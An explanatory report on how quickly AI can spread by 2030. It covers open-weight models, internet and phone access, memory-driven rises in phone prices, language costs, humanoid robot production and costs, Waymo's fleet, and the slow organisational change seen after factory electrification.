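The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to the June edition of *The Epoch Brief*. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. For translation, tutoring or office work, a model from four months ago is nearly as useful as today's. The delay matters more in computer security, where attackers may have the newer model.

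Open weights reduce dependence on any one company or government. Several providers can offer the same model and compete on price, and nobody can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. They don't remove the need for hardware. If each parameter takes half a byte, as in the version of Kimi K2.6 that Epoch AI analysed, the memory needed just to hold the model is:

| Parameters | Memory | Typical machine |
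|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A recent laptop |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | A PC with a large graphics card |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB |

Renting eight chips for a year at India's subsidised price would cost about $50,000. The same money would buy 12.5 billion output tokens from Kimi K2.6 at $4 per million, enough for about 34,000 answers of 1,000 tokens every day. An organisation that needs fewer answers would save money by buying them from a provider. The break-even point would be somewhat lower in practice, because providers also charge for the text users send. Running a large model locally therefore makes financial sense for a ministry or a big bank, but seldom for a small firm unless it must keep its data in-house.

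Smaller models are improving quickly. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matched Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, on several benchmarks. Those results don't show that it is as reliable as Grok 4 on other tasks, and long agent sessions would strain a single PC. But a clinic or school with one good computer can run a model of that size without an export licence, a foreign provider or a working undersea cable.

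## Who can get online to use AI?

About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and most of them live within range of a mobile signal. The biggest barrier is the price of a phone, which is rising sharply because of a shortage of memory chips. Worldwide, though, the working-age people who are online but don't use AI far outnumber those who are offline.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026).

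| | High-income countries | Low-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 93% | 32% | 76% |
| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | Over 95% | 57% | 84% |
| Live within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% | 59% |

The difference in 5G coverage is the largest of the three but matters least for AI. A chatbot answer of a few hundred words is a few kilobytes of text, which 3G can carry easily, and 97% of people live within reach of at least 3G. Faster networks help mainly with images, video and live speech.

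Low-income countries account for only roughly 480 million of the 2 billion people offline, because their total population is only about 700 million. Most of the others live in middle-income countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria.

### Most people online don't use AI

By Microsoft's count, 17.8% of working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Dividing that by the 76% of people who are online gives 23%, so roughly three out of four internet users did not use AI.

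The division is rough because Microsoft covers ages 15 to 64, while the ITU covers everyone, including small children. Internet use is probably higher among working-age people, and if 85% of them are online, the share of those internet users who use AI falls to 21%. Microsoft also adjusts its AI estimate for internet penetration (*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026), so an error in a country's internet figure can carry over into its AI figure. But AI use would have to more than double, to 38%, before half of internet users were using it, and neither problem is likely to cause an error that large.

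If 80% of working-age people are online, about 62% are online but don't use AI, and 20% are offline. Connecting everyone would therefore change nothing for most non-users, because they are already online.

In low-income countries, by contrast, limited internet access would keep AI use low even if most people online adopted it. If people online there used AI at the worldwide rate of 23%, about 7% of the population would use it. At 70%, the adoption rate of the United Arab Emirates, the share would be 22%.

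Internet use in low-income countries, which limits how many people there can use AI, may not be rising as fast as it seems. The ITU's previous edition put it at 23%, Developing Telecoms reported, nine points below the new figure. World internet use rose by only two points in the same year. Much of the larger jump probably comes from revised data or changes in which countries count as low-income.

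### Coverage and usage gaps

The GSMA (2026), which represents mobile operators, estimates that 3.1 billion people had a mobile internet signal but didn't use the internet at the end of 2025 (the usage gap). Another 300 million or so, about 4% of the world, had no signal (the coverage gap).

Together these gaps come to 3.4 billion people, far more than the ITU's 2 billion, because the GSMA counts people as online only if they use mobile internet on their own device. Another 710 million people got online through shared phones in 2024, according to *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, and some people use only a computer. The GSMA's total also includes children. For adults in low- and middle-income countries, the GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports 810 million women and 595 million men without mobile internet. Their total of 1.4 billion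 is probably a better guide to how many adults these barriers keep from using AI.

Africa shows that expanding coverage doesn't by itself bring most people online. The share of people without mobile internet coverage (the coverage gap) fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who had coverage but didn't use it (the usage gap) rose by nearly 20 points to 64%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Coverage therefore grew by 32 points, but use grew by only about 13, from roughly 14% to 27% of the population. The usage gap widened because many people who gained coverage didn't go online, not because people gave up the internet. By the GSMA's latest count, 92% of Africans have coverage and 28% use mobile internet on their own device (Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026)).

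### The price of a phone

In the GSMA's surveys, the price of a phone is the largest barrier to mobile internet use, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phones cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. The GSMA represents mobile operators, which gain from cheaper phones and set data prices themselves, so it has a reason to emphasise the price of phones. Still, people need a phone before they can use any mobile data, and they usually have to pay for it all at once.

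Entry-level phones became more affordable between 2020 and 2024. Their median price rose by 12.5%, to $54, but incomes rose faster, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. The memory shortage then made phones less affordable, and makers of cheap phones can save little on other parts to offset the higher cost of memory.

Omdia, a market research company, warned in July 2026 that the cost of memory in phones selling for under $100 could rise by 400% in a year. *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (TechNews, 2026) reports the warning and says that the cost of materials would rise from about $14 to $70. Those figures must be for memory alone, because they match the 400% increase and $14 would hardly buy all the parts of a phone.

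According to the GSMA, memory cost over twice as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it had two quarters earlier, which would raise the $14 memory cost to about $28. *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that memory made up more than 64% of component costs in phones under $99 that quarter. These figures imply a total component cost of about $44, including $16 for the screen, battery, processor and other parts.

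| Under-$100 phone | Memory | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $14 | $16 | $30 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $28 | $16 | $44 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $70 | $16 | $86 |

After assembly, shipping, tax and the shop's margin, a phone with $86 of parts can't sell for much less than $100 without a loss, so manufacturers have made fewer phones at that price. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reports that companies shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and that these shipments fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. A fall of that size over a full year would mean about 100 million fewer phones. For comparison, 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025. Many of those phones would have replaced old ones, so the loss of new users will be smaller, but it could still be large.

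Smartphone shipments have fallen most in Africa, from 22.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 13.7 million a year later. That is a drop of 40%, compared with 20% worldwide. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by nearly 70%, while sales of basic phones rose by 27%, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026). The average smartphone price rose by about 40% over the year to $222, but much of the increase is because cheap phones made up a smaller share of shipments.

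第一财经's *机构：第三季度非洲智能手机出货量同比下降40%* (2026) reports that Omdia expects African smartphone shipments to fall by 23% in 2026 and another 25% in 2027, which would leave them 42% below their 2025 level. IDC expects memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028 and says the era of the cheap smartphone is over. The price forecast is plausible, but declaring the end of cheap smartphones goes too far, because memory prices have fallen sharply after earlier shortages. If they fell that way again, manufacturers could once more build a phone from $30 of parts.

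Operators had hoped to sell a $40 smartphone and planned to launch the first models by late 2026, starting in six African countries. NTU (2026) cites an estimate that this price could bring another 20 million people in sub-Saharan Africa online. But memory alone costs $70, so a $40 phone now needs a large subsidy or much less memory.

Payment by instalments is more promising in the short term. If buyers pay over a year, a phone that costs 76% of a month's income takes about 6% of their income each month, before interest. The seller has to accept that some buyers will stop paying, although it can lock their phones remotely. Refurbished phones also help, but the supply will shrink if people in richer countries keep their phones longer.

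### Data, electricity and literacy

Mobile data is now cheap for most people. The median price of a basic monthly mobile data plan is 1.2% of average income worldwide, below the usual affordability target of 2%. In the least developed countries it is 6.1%, and someone earning half the average there would pay 12.2% of their income.

Using AI by text adds little to this cost. A daily exchange of 2,000 tokens is about 10 kilobytes, or 0.3 megabytes a month. Even if the app used a hundred times as much data to load everything else, the total would be under 1% of the 3.4 gigabytes that an average mobile broadband subscription uses each month in low-income countries. The price of data keeps people offline, but it isn't much of a barrier to text-based AI for those already online.

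Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A phone uses only about 5 kilowatt-hours a year, but people without a socket have to pay someone to charge it. At 15 cents per charge, charging a phone every other day costs about $27 a year, half the price of a $54 phone. A basic phone can last several days on one charge, which is another reason not to switch to a smartphone. Mobile towers need power too, and *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) discusses unreliable energy in its chapter on the coverage gap. Power for both homes and towers is usually worse in rural areas, where 63% of people use the internet, compared with 82% in cities.

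About 750 million adults can't read a simple sentence, and many others read too slowly to use a screen full of text comfortably. People also have to know how to install an app, recover a password and recognise fraud. Although someone would still have to set up the phone, speech could make AI easier to use than most of the internet.

The ITU estimates that 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet worldwide. The gap is wider in low- and middle-income countries, where 74% of men and 65% of women use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* (2026). Women in many of these countries earn less and have had less schooling than men, so fewer of them can afford a phone. In a household with one phone, a man often controls it. Cheaper phones would narrow the gap but wouldn't close it where families object to women going online.

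### When the model knows little of the language

People with a phone, data and electricity may still find AI of little use in their own language. Language models learn from text, and most languages have very little of it online. A model may write fluent English but make grammatical mistakes in Hausa or Quechua, get local terms wrong or lack facts about the places where these languages are spoken. Some of what models learn in one language carries over to others, so performance in these languages improves as models get better. Testing that performance is also harder, because few people have written tests in these languages.

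The same shortage of text can make each answer more expensive. Before training a model, developers build a vocabulary of tokens by merging the sequences of bytes that occur most often in a large sample of text. A common English word usually becomes one token. Words in languages that are rare in the sample are split into more tokens, at worst one per byte. Computers normally store an English letter as one byte but a Hindi, Thai or Amharic character as three. In the worst case, a phrase of 20 Amharic characters takes 60 tokens, while its English translation might take 10. Larger vocabularies built from more varied text have made such extreme cases less common.

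If an answer needs three times as many tokens in another language as in English, it costs three times as much to generate and takes about three times as long. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer in English costs 0.4 cents, and the same answer in the other language costs 1.2 cents. One user would hardly notice the difference, but a company answering a million questions a month would pay $12,000 instead of $4,000. Users would also reach token limits sooner, and the model could process only a third as much of a long document.

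Microsoft attributes faster adoption in Asia partly to better AI in Asian languages. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest increases in early 2026. The explanation is plausible, since a chatbot that writes awkward Japanese is much less useful in a Japanese office. But models improved in many other ways during the same period, and Microsoft sells AI products in all three countries. The increases in Japan and South Korea show that language can hold back people who are already connected. However, Japanese and Korean have a great deal of text online, so these increases reveal little about how quickly models will improve in languages with far less.

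### Ways round a missing smartphone

Voice services could reach many people who own only a basic phone, because the phone needs no internet connection. The caller dials a number, software turns the speech into text, a language model writes an answer and another program reads it aloud. OpenAI showed that this works when it opened such a number for ChatGPT in the United States in December 2024.

In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, and 32% of the population use the internet. These figures cover different age groups, but a good voice service over ordinary phone calls could considerably increase the number of people able to use AI. Most of the cost would be the call itself. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, which would cost less than a cent to generate at Kimi's price, while the call would cost 20 cents at 2 cents a minute. A government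 or phone company could make calls free for health or farming advice. Speech recognition is a harder problem because it works worst in languages with few recordings, which many basic-phone owners speak.

Small models that run on a phone avoid data charges and work without a signal, but they need memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, which would cost $96 at the September 2026 contract price for ordinary computer memory. Phone memory is a different type with a different price, but it would still add too much to the cost of a cheap phone. Models with 1 or 2 billion parameters can fit on some cheap phones, but they make more mistakes. Until memory gets cheaper, offline models make more sense on a shared computer.

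Satellites mainly help people who have no mobile signal. GSA (2026), an association of mobile equipment suppliers, counted 97 operators investing in links between satellites and ordinary phones by March. These links are slow, but text needs little capacity. If satellites covered all 300 million people without a signal, and these people went online at the worldwide rate for people with coverage (61%), there would be about 180 million new users. At Africa's rate of 30%, there would be 90 million. The other 3.1 billion people without mobile internet of their own already have a signal.

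Sharing phones already gets more people online than satellites could, and it suits occasional AI use. A family can ask a few questions a day on one phone, and a farm adviser with a smartphone can ask a chatbot questions for dozens of farmers. None of those farmers would appear in adoption statistics. Sharing works less well for private matters such as health, or for someone who needs AI throughout the working day. It also lets the phone's owner control who uses it and when.

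Voice lines and shared phones look like the most useful of these options before 2030, because they rely on devices people already have. They can give many more people occasional answers, but they offer little help with work that takes hours or requires documents.

### How many people will still be offline in 2030?

The ITU estimates that 71% of the world's people used the internet in 2024, 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026, an average rise of 2.5 points a year. The world will have about 8.6 billion people in 2030. The table shows how many of them would be offline if internet use grew at different rates from 2026.

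| Yearly rise in internet use | Share offline in 2030 | People offline in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 14% | 1.2 billion |
| 2 points | 16% | 1.4 billion |
| 1 point | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| None | 24% | 2.1 billion |

Progress will probably be slower than in the past two years. The number of new mobile internet users fell from 190 million in 2024 to 160 million in 2025, before most of the increase in phone prices. World population grows by about 70 million a year, so 160 million new users reduce the number of people offline by about 90 million. At that pace, about 1.6 billion people would still be offline in 2030, which is a reasonable central estimate within a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.8 billion. The lower end would require memory prices to start falling by about 2028.

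The number of people offline today is also uncertain. ITU (2025) cut its estimate for 2024 from 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion, and a year later the agency cut its 2025 estimate from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. Given these cuts, there may already be fewer than 2 billion people offline.

If 1.6 billion people were still offline in 2030, about 81% of the world's population would be online, leaving room for worldwide AI adoption to quadruple. Low-income countries would have much less room. If internet use there rose by three percentage points a year, faster than the recent world average, it would reach 44% in 2030. More than half of their people would still need a voice line or someone else's help to use AI.

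## How fast can robots be built and put to work?

Factories will make roughly 54,000 humanoid robots in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they could be making several million a year by the end of 2030, still very few compared with the world's 3.6 billion workers. For now, the limit is demand rather than production, because most humanoids can't do enough useful work for companies to want many more of them.

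Software spreads faster than robots because copying it costs almost nothing. A company that improves a chatbot can give every user the new version overnight, but a robot company has to build each machine, ship it, fit it into a workplace and repair it when it breaks. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running and one to two weeks to set up each copy of it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). New software can improve robots already in use, so their abilities may grow much faster than their numbers.

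### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated 2025 production for Epoch AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

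They don't expect humanoid output to keep doubling every six months, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers have wanted the robots for research or publicity. They consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, because companies buy them for inspection and security work.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will reach about 54,000. Quarterly shipments rose from an average of about 11,000 in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, a rate at which they double about every eight months.

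Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 for the first half and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. TechNode (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids in the lower count.

Over 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The difference may be mainly in whether robots that companies rent out for shows count as commercial. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

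### What wartime production suggests

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would far exceed supply. To estimate how quickly manufacturers could respond, Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after earlier surges in demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
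| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, which multiplies it by 2.5 each year. If a surge in demand caused a similar speed-up, output would instead multiply by 3.5 to 5.5 each year. After three years at those rates, it would reach about 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, close to their own range of 10 to 30 million.

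Robot production could grow more slowly or more quickly than the comparison suggests. Wartime governments could order car companies to build tanks, and no government is likely to do the same for robots. But robots that could replace a large share of manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so they could attract more investment.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière estimate that with unlimited money, a company could probably open a robot factory in China in six to nine months, although ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, but companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

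Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Companies would need about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The floor area could be a serious underestimate, because it assumes that the American company Agility's factory will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. That factory now makes 500 a year at most.

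The component in tightest supply is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types.

| Reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year from that output |
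|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Today's reducer output could therefore support about 500,000 humanoids a year, nine times the number shipped in 2026. The practical limit is lower, because robotic arms and other machines need reducers too. If robots with dexterous hands, like Tesla's Optimus, became the norm, each might need three times as many reducers, and today's output would cover only about 170,000 robots a year. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at around 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

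Reducer production should be much easier to expand than memory chip production. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than those of chip factories, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

### How many robots by 2030?

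If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Production of simpler machines could grow further. Even on the cautious estimate, it would reach 2 to 5 million quadrupeds and 100 to 200 million drones a year.

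Forecasts that don't assume a surge are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would require growth of about 75% a year from the 2026 level. Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

Manufacturers' own targets deserve more doubt. In July AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but by September it had made only 20,000 humanoids in total (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had hoped for high production of the Optimus robot in 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that in January he warned early output would be "agonizingly slow" because almost every part and step was new.

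Ten million robots would equal about 0.3% of the world's workforce. Robots can work longer hours than people, but this changes the figure only slightly. A robot that runs for 6,000 hours a year at half human speed does the work of one and a half people who each work 2,000 hours, which raises the share to 0.4%. Fewer than 10 million robots would be in use at the end of 2030, even if annual output reached that level by then. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year three years later, manufacturers would make about 7.5 million robots in that time.

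The effect could be much larger if the robots were concentrated in one place. If all 10 million robots went to Chinese factories, which employ roughly 100 million people, there would be one for every ten workers.

Installing robots could take more people than manufacturing them. If each robot had its own workstation and a team took one to two weeks to set it up, installing 10 million robots a year would require 200,000 to 400,000 full-time teams. Several robots could share a workstation, and better software should shorten the setup, but even a fifth as many teams would be a large new workforce.

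### Why one estimate reaches a billion

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Benjamin Todd, 2025) estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year within five years. The world makes 90 million cars a year, averaging about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If the factories were half as efficient at making robots, by weight, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

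Todd and Epoch AI both assume that robots can already do the work, and neither counts robots helping to build more robots. They differ mainly in how they measure factory capacity. Todd uses weight and gets about nine robots for every car a factory now makes, while Epoch AI uses floor area and gets slightly less than one. At Epoch AI's ratio, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year.

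Todd also leaves out the supply of individual parts, though he says one of them might become a bottleneck. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Epoch AI's count of parts is the better guide to 2030, because a humanoid consists largely of motors, gears and sensors, while much of a car's weight is sheet metal and castings. Epoch AI's floor-area estimate is weaker because it relies heavily on one new factory.

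Todd accepts that growth could take much longer. If car factories weren't converted and output doubled every year from 10,000 robots, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* similarly expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

### What robots can do reliably

Robots work best where the task and the surroundings hardly change. AgiBot's G2 worked on a tablet production line for almost three days without a break, according to Jin's *Люди так не могут* (2026). AgiBot also says its robots separate good products from faulty ones with 100% success. These are a manufacturer's figures for one kind of job. Humanoids now work in car factories too, but people are still faster, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are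 Still Faster* (2026).

Factory robots need very low error rates because they repeat each task so often. Suppose a robot handles one part every 30 seconds for 16 hours a day, which is 1,920 parts. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about 19 times a day, and if each failure takes someone five minutes to deal with, that adds up to more than an hour and a half. A 99.9% success rate would reduce this to about two failures a day.

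Homes are much harder because every room is different. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks. Humanoids from the American company Figure did better in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels or making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. Without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, they completed 9%.

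Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. If a task has ten equally hard steps, a 56% success rate on the whole task means about 94% on each step. To finish the task 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Its error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of more than 50.

Progress has sometimes been very fast. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges that their designer expected to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, with a robot that washed windows and spread peanut butter. This suggests that better software can achieve a lot with existing hardware, although completing a challenge is easier than doing the same job every day.

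General AI models can't yet replace software trained for a particular robot. Anthropic found that the models it tested couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a program already trained to turn commands into movements. This could change before 2030, since Anthropic's composite score for controlling robots more than tripled between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Companies are still buying cautiously. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

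Shipment counts are also a poor measure of how much work robots do. In October AgiBot proposed a measure called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and their relative output (温, 2026, *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*). If a company owns 1,000 robots but only 600 are active, each working 10 hours a day at half the standard output, the total is 3,000 effective hours a day, equivalent to 375 people on eight-hour shifts. Independent figures of this kind would be far more useful than shipment counts.

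### Driverless taxis, city by city

Driverless taxis already do paid work reliably, but they have spread slowly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Six years later it had 4,000 to 4,500 cars operating in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

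In each new city, Waymo has to map the streets, test its cars, satisfy regulators and set up depots to charge, clean and repair the cars. It announced its plans for Tampa in November 2025 and opened there the following September. Even then, it admitted users gradually in Tampa, Denver and San Diego, after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

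The number of cities can therefore make the service seem larger than it is. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates from September.

| Area | Cars | Service area |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 860 km² |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 310 km² |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | Over 900 km² |
| Austin | Over 300 | Over 390 km² |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 km² |
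| Denver | Dozens | 155 km² |

Once Waymo operates in a city, it can expand its service area there quickly. In October it added almost 650 km² across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But each car can carry only a limited number of people a day. In September, Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California, or roughly 24 per car, and its cars drove nearly half their distance without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

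Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The first target looks harder because it would mean adding about 400 cars a week from late October 2026, compared with 230 a week in 2027. Even 20,000 cars would be only about one and a half times the number of yellow-taxi licences in New York. If the fleet then doubled every year, it would reach 160,000 by the end of 2030, while the United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles.

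### What an hour of robot work costs

A $30,000 robot that lasts 15,000 hours costs $2 an hour, before maintenance and supervision. The price is realistic for some models. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $300 million, or roughly $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped, although some of that money came from other products and services. The lifetime is much less certain, because most humanoids are less than a year old and so have run for fewer than 8,760 hours.

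Todd assumes that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, or $1.67 an hour for a robot that works 6,000 hours a year. Electricity costs about 3 cents an hour. He also assumes that the robot's AI model processes 180,000 tokens an hour. That would have cost about $10 with OpenAI's most expensive model when he wrote. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, the same tokens would cost 72 cents.

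The table adds one supervisor for every ten robots, on the same pay as the workers. The labour costs are round figures for warehouse or factory work, including benefits.

| Per hour | United States | China | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Maintenance | $1.67 | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Electricity and computing | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
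| Robot, total | $7.42 | $5.12 | $4.52 |
| Human worker | $30 | $7 | $1 |
| Speed at which the robot breaks even | 25% of human speed | 73% | 452% |

A robot that works at a quarter of human speed would already pay for itself in the United States, but in Bangladesh it would have to work more than four times as fast as a person. If robots sold for $2,000, the price Todd thinks mass production could eventually reach, the total cost of a robot in Bangladesh would fall to about $1.10 an hour, most of it for computing. Robot prices are unlikely to fall that far by 2030.

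Supervision matters most where wages are high. If an American robot needed a person watching it all the time, it would cost over $34 an hour, more than the worker it was meant to replace. With one supervisor for every two robots, it would cost about $19 an hour and have to reach 65% of human speed to break even. A robot that often fails needs more supervision, so it is hard to justify even in a rich country.

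Using the robot for fewer hours also raises its cost per hour. If a factory runs one shift of 2,000 hours a year and replaces the robot with a better model after three years, the purchase price alone comes to $5 an hour. Warehouses and factories that run day and night will find robots worthwhile first.

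## Why do organisations take years to change how they work?

Much of the work that AI could do by 2030 requires only software that organisations can already buy, not robots. Organisations still tend to benefit slowly, because a new technology usually brings gains only after people rearrange their work around it. Factory electrification is the best-known example. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as HNN recounts, but American manufacturers gained little from electricity until the 1920s.

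### Forty years of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David explained this delay when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), he argued that factories had experienced the same delay a century earlier.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft running through the building. Leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work, and owners built factories several floors high to keep the shafts short.

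Many of the first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one or a few large motors and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but everyone worked as before. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs and the new motor cut the power bill by a third, total costs fell by just 1%.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved only a short distance between steps. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, with cranes and skylights in the space that shafts had taken up, and rebuild one part of the plant without stopping the rest. These changes saved labour and floor space, which cost far more than power.

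In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first generating stations. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster than in the previous decade, and David linked roughly half of the improvement to the spread of motors.

Owners had good reason to keep a steam-powered factory that still made money until it wore out, so electric layouts came first in growing industries that were building new plants anyway. Electricity was also expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to work out how to design a factory without drive shafts.

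AI needs no new building, so the 40 years that electrification took is a poor forecast for it. David later answered sceptics who thought electrification had little in common even with computers. The comparison is useful for the order of events. Factory owners bought electric motors long before they redesigned their factories, and most of the gain came from the redesign.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

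Economists call spending on this redesign complementary investment. It covers the skills, data, software and reorganisation that a new technology requires before it pays off. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to put its records into a usable form, decide which claims need a person, retrain its staff and find out where the system makes mistakes. Most of this investment is employees' time, which national accounts record as a running cost even though the firm will use the results for years.

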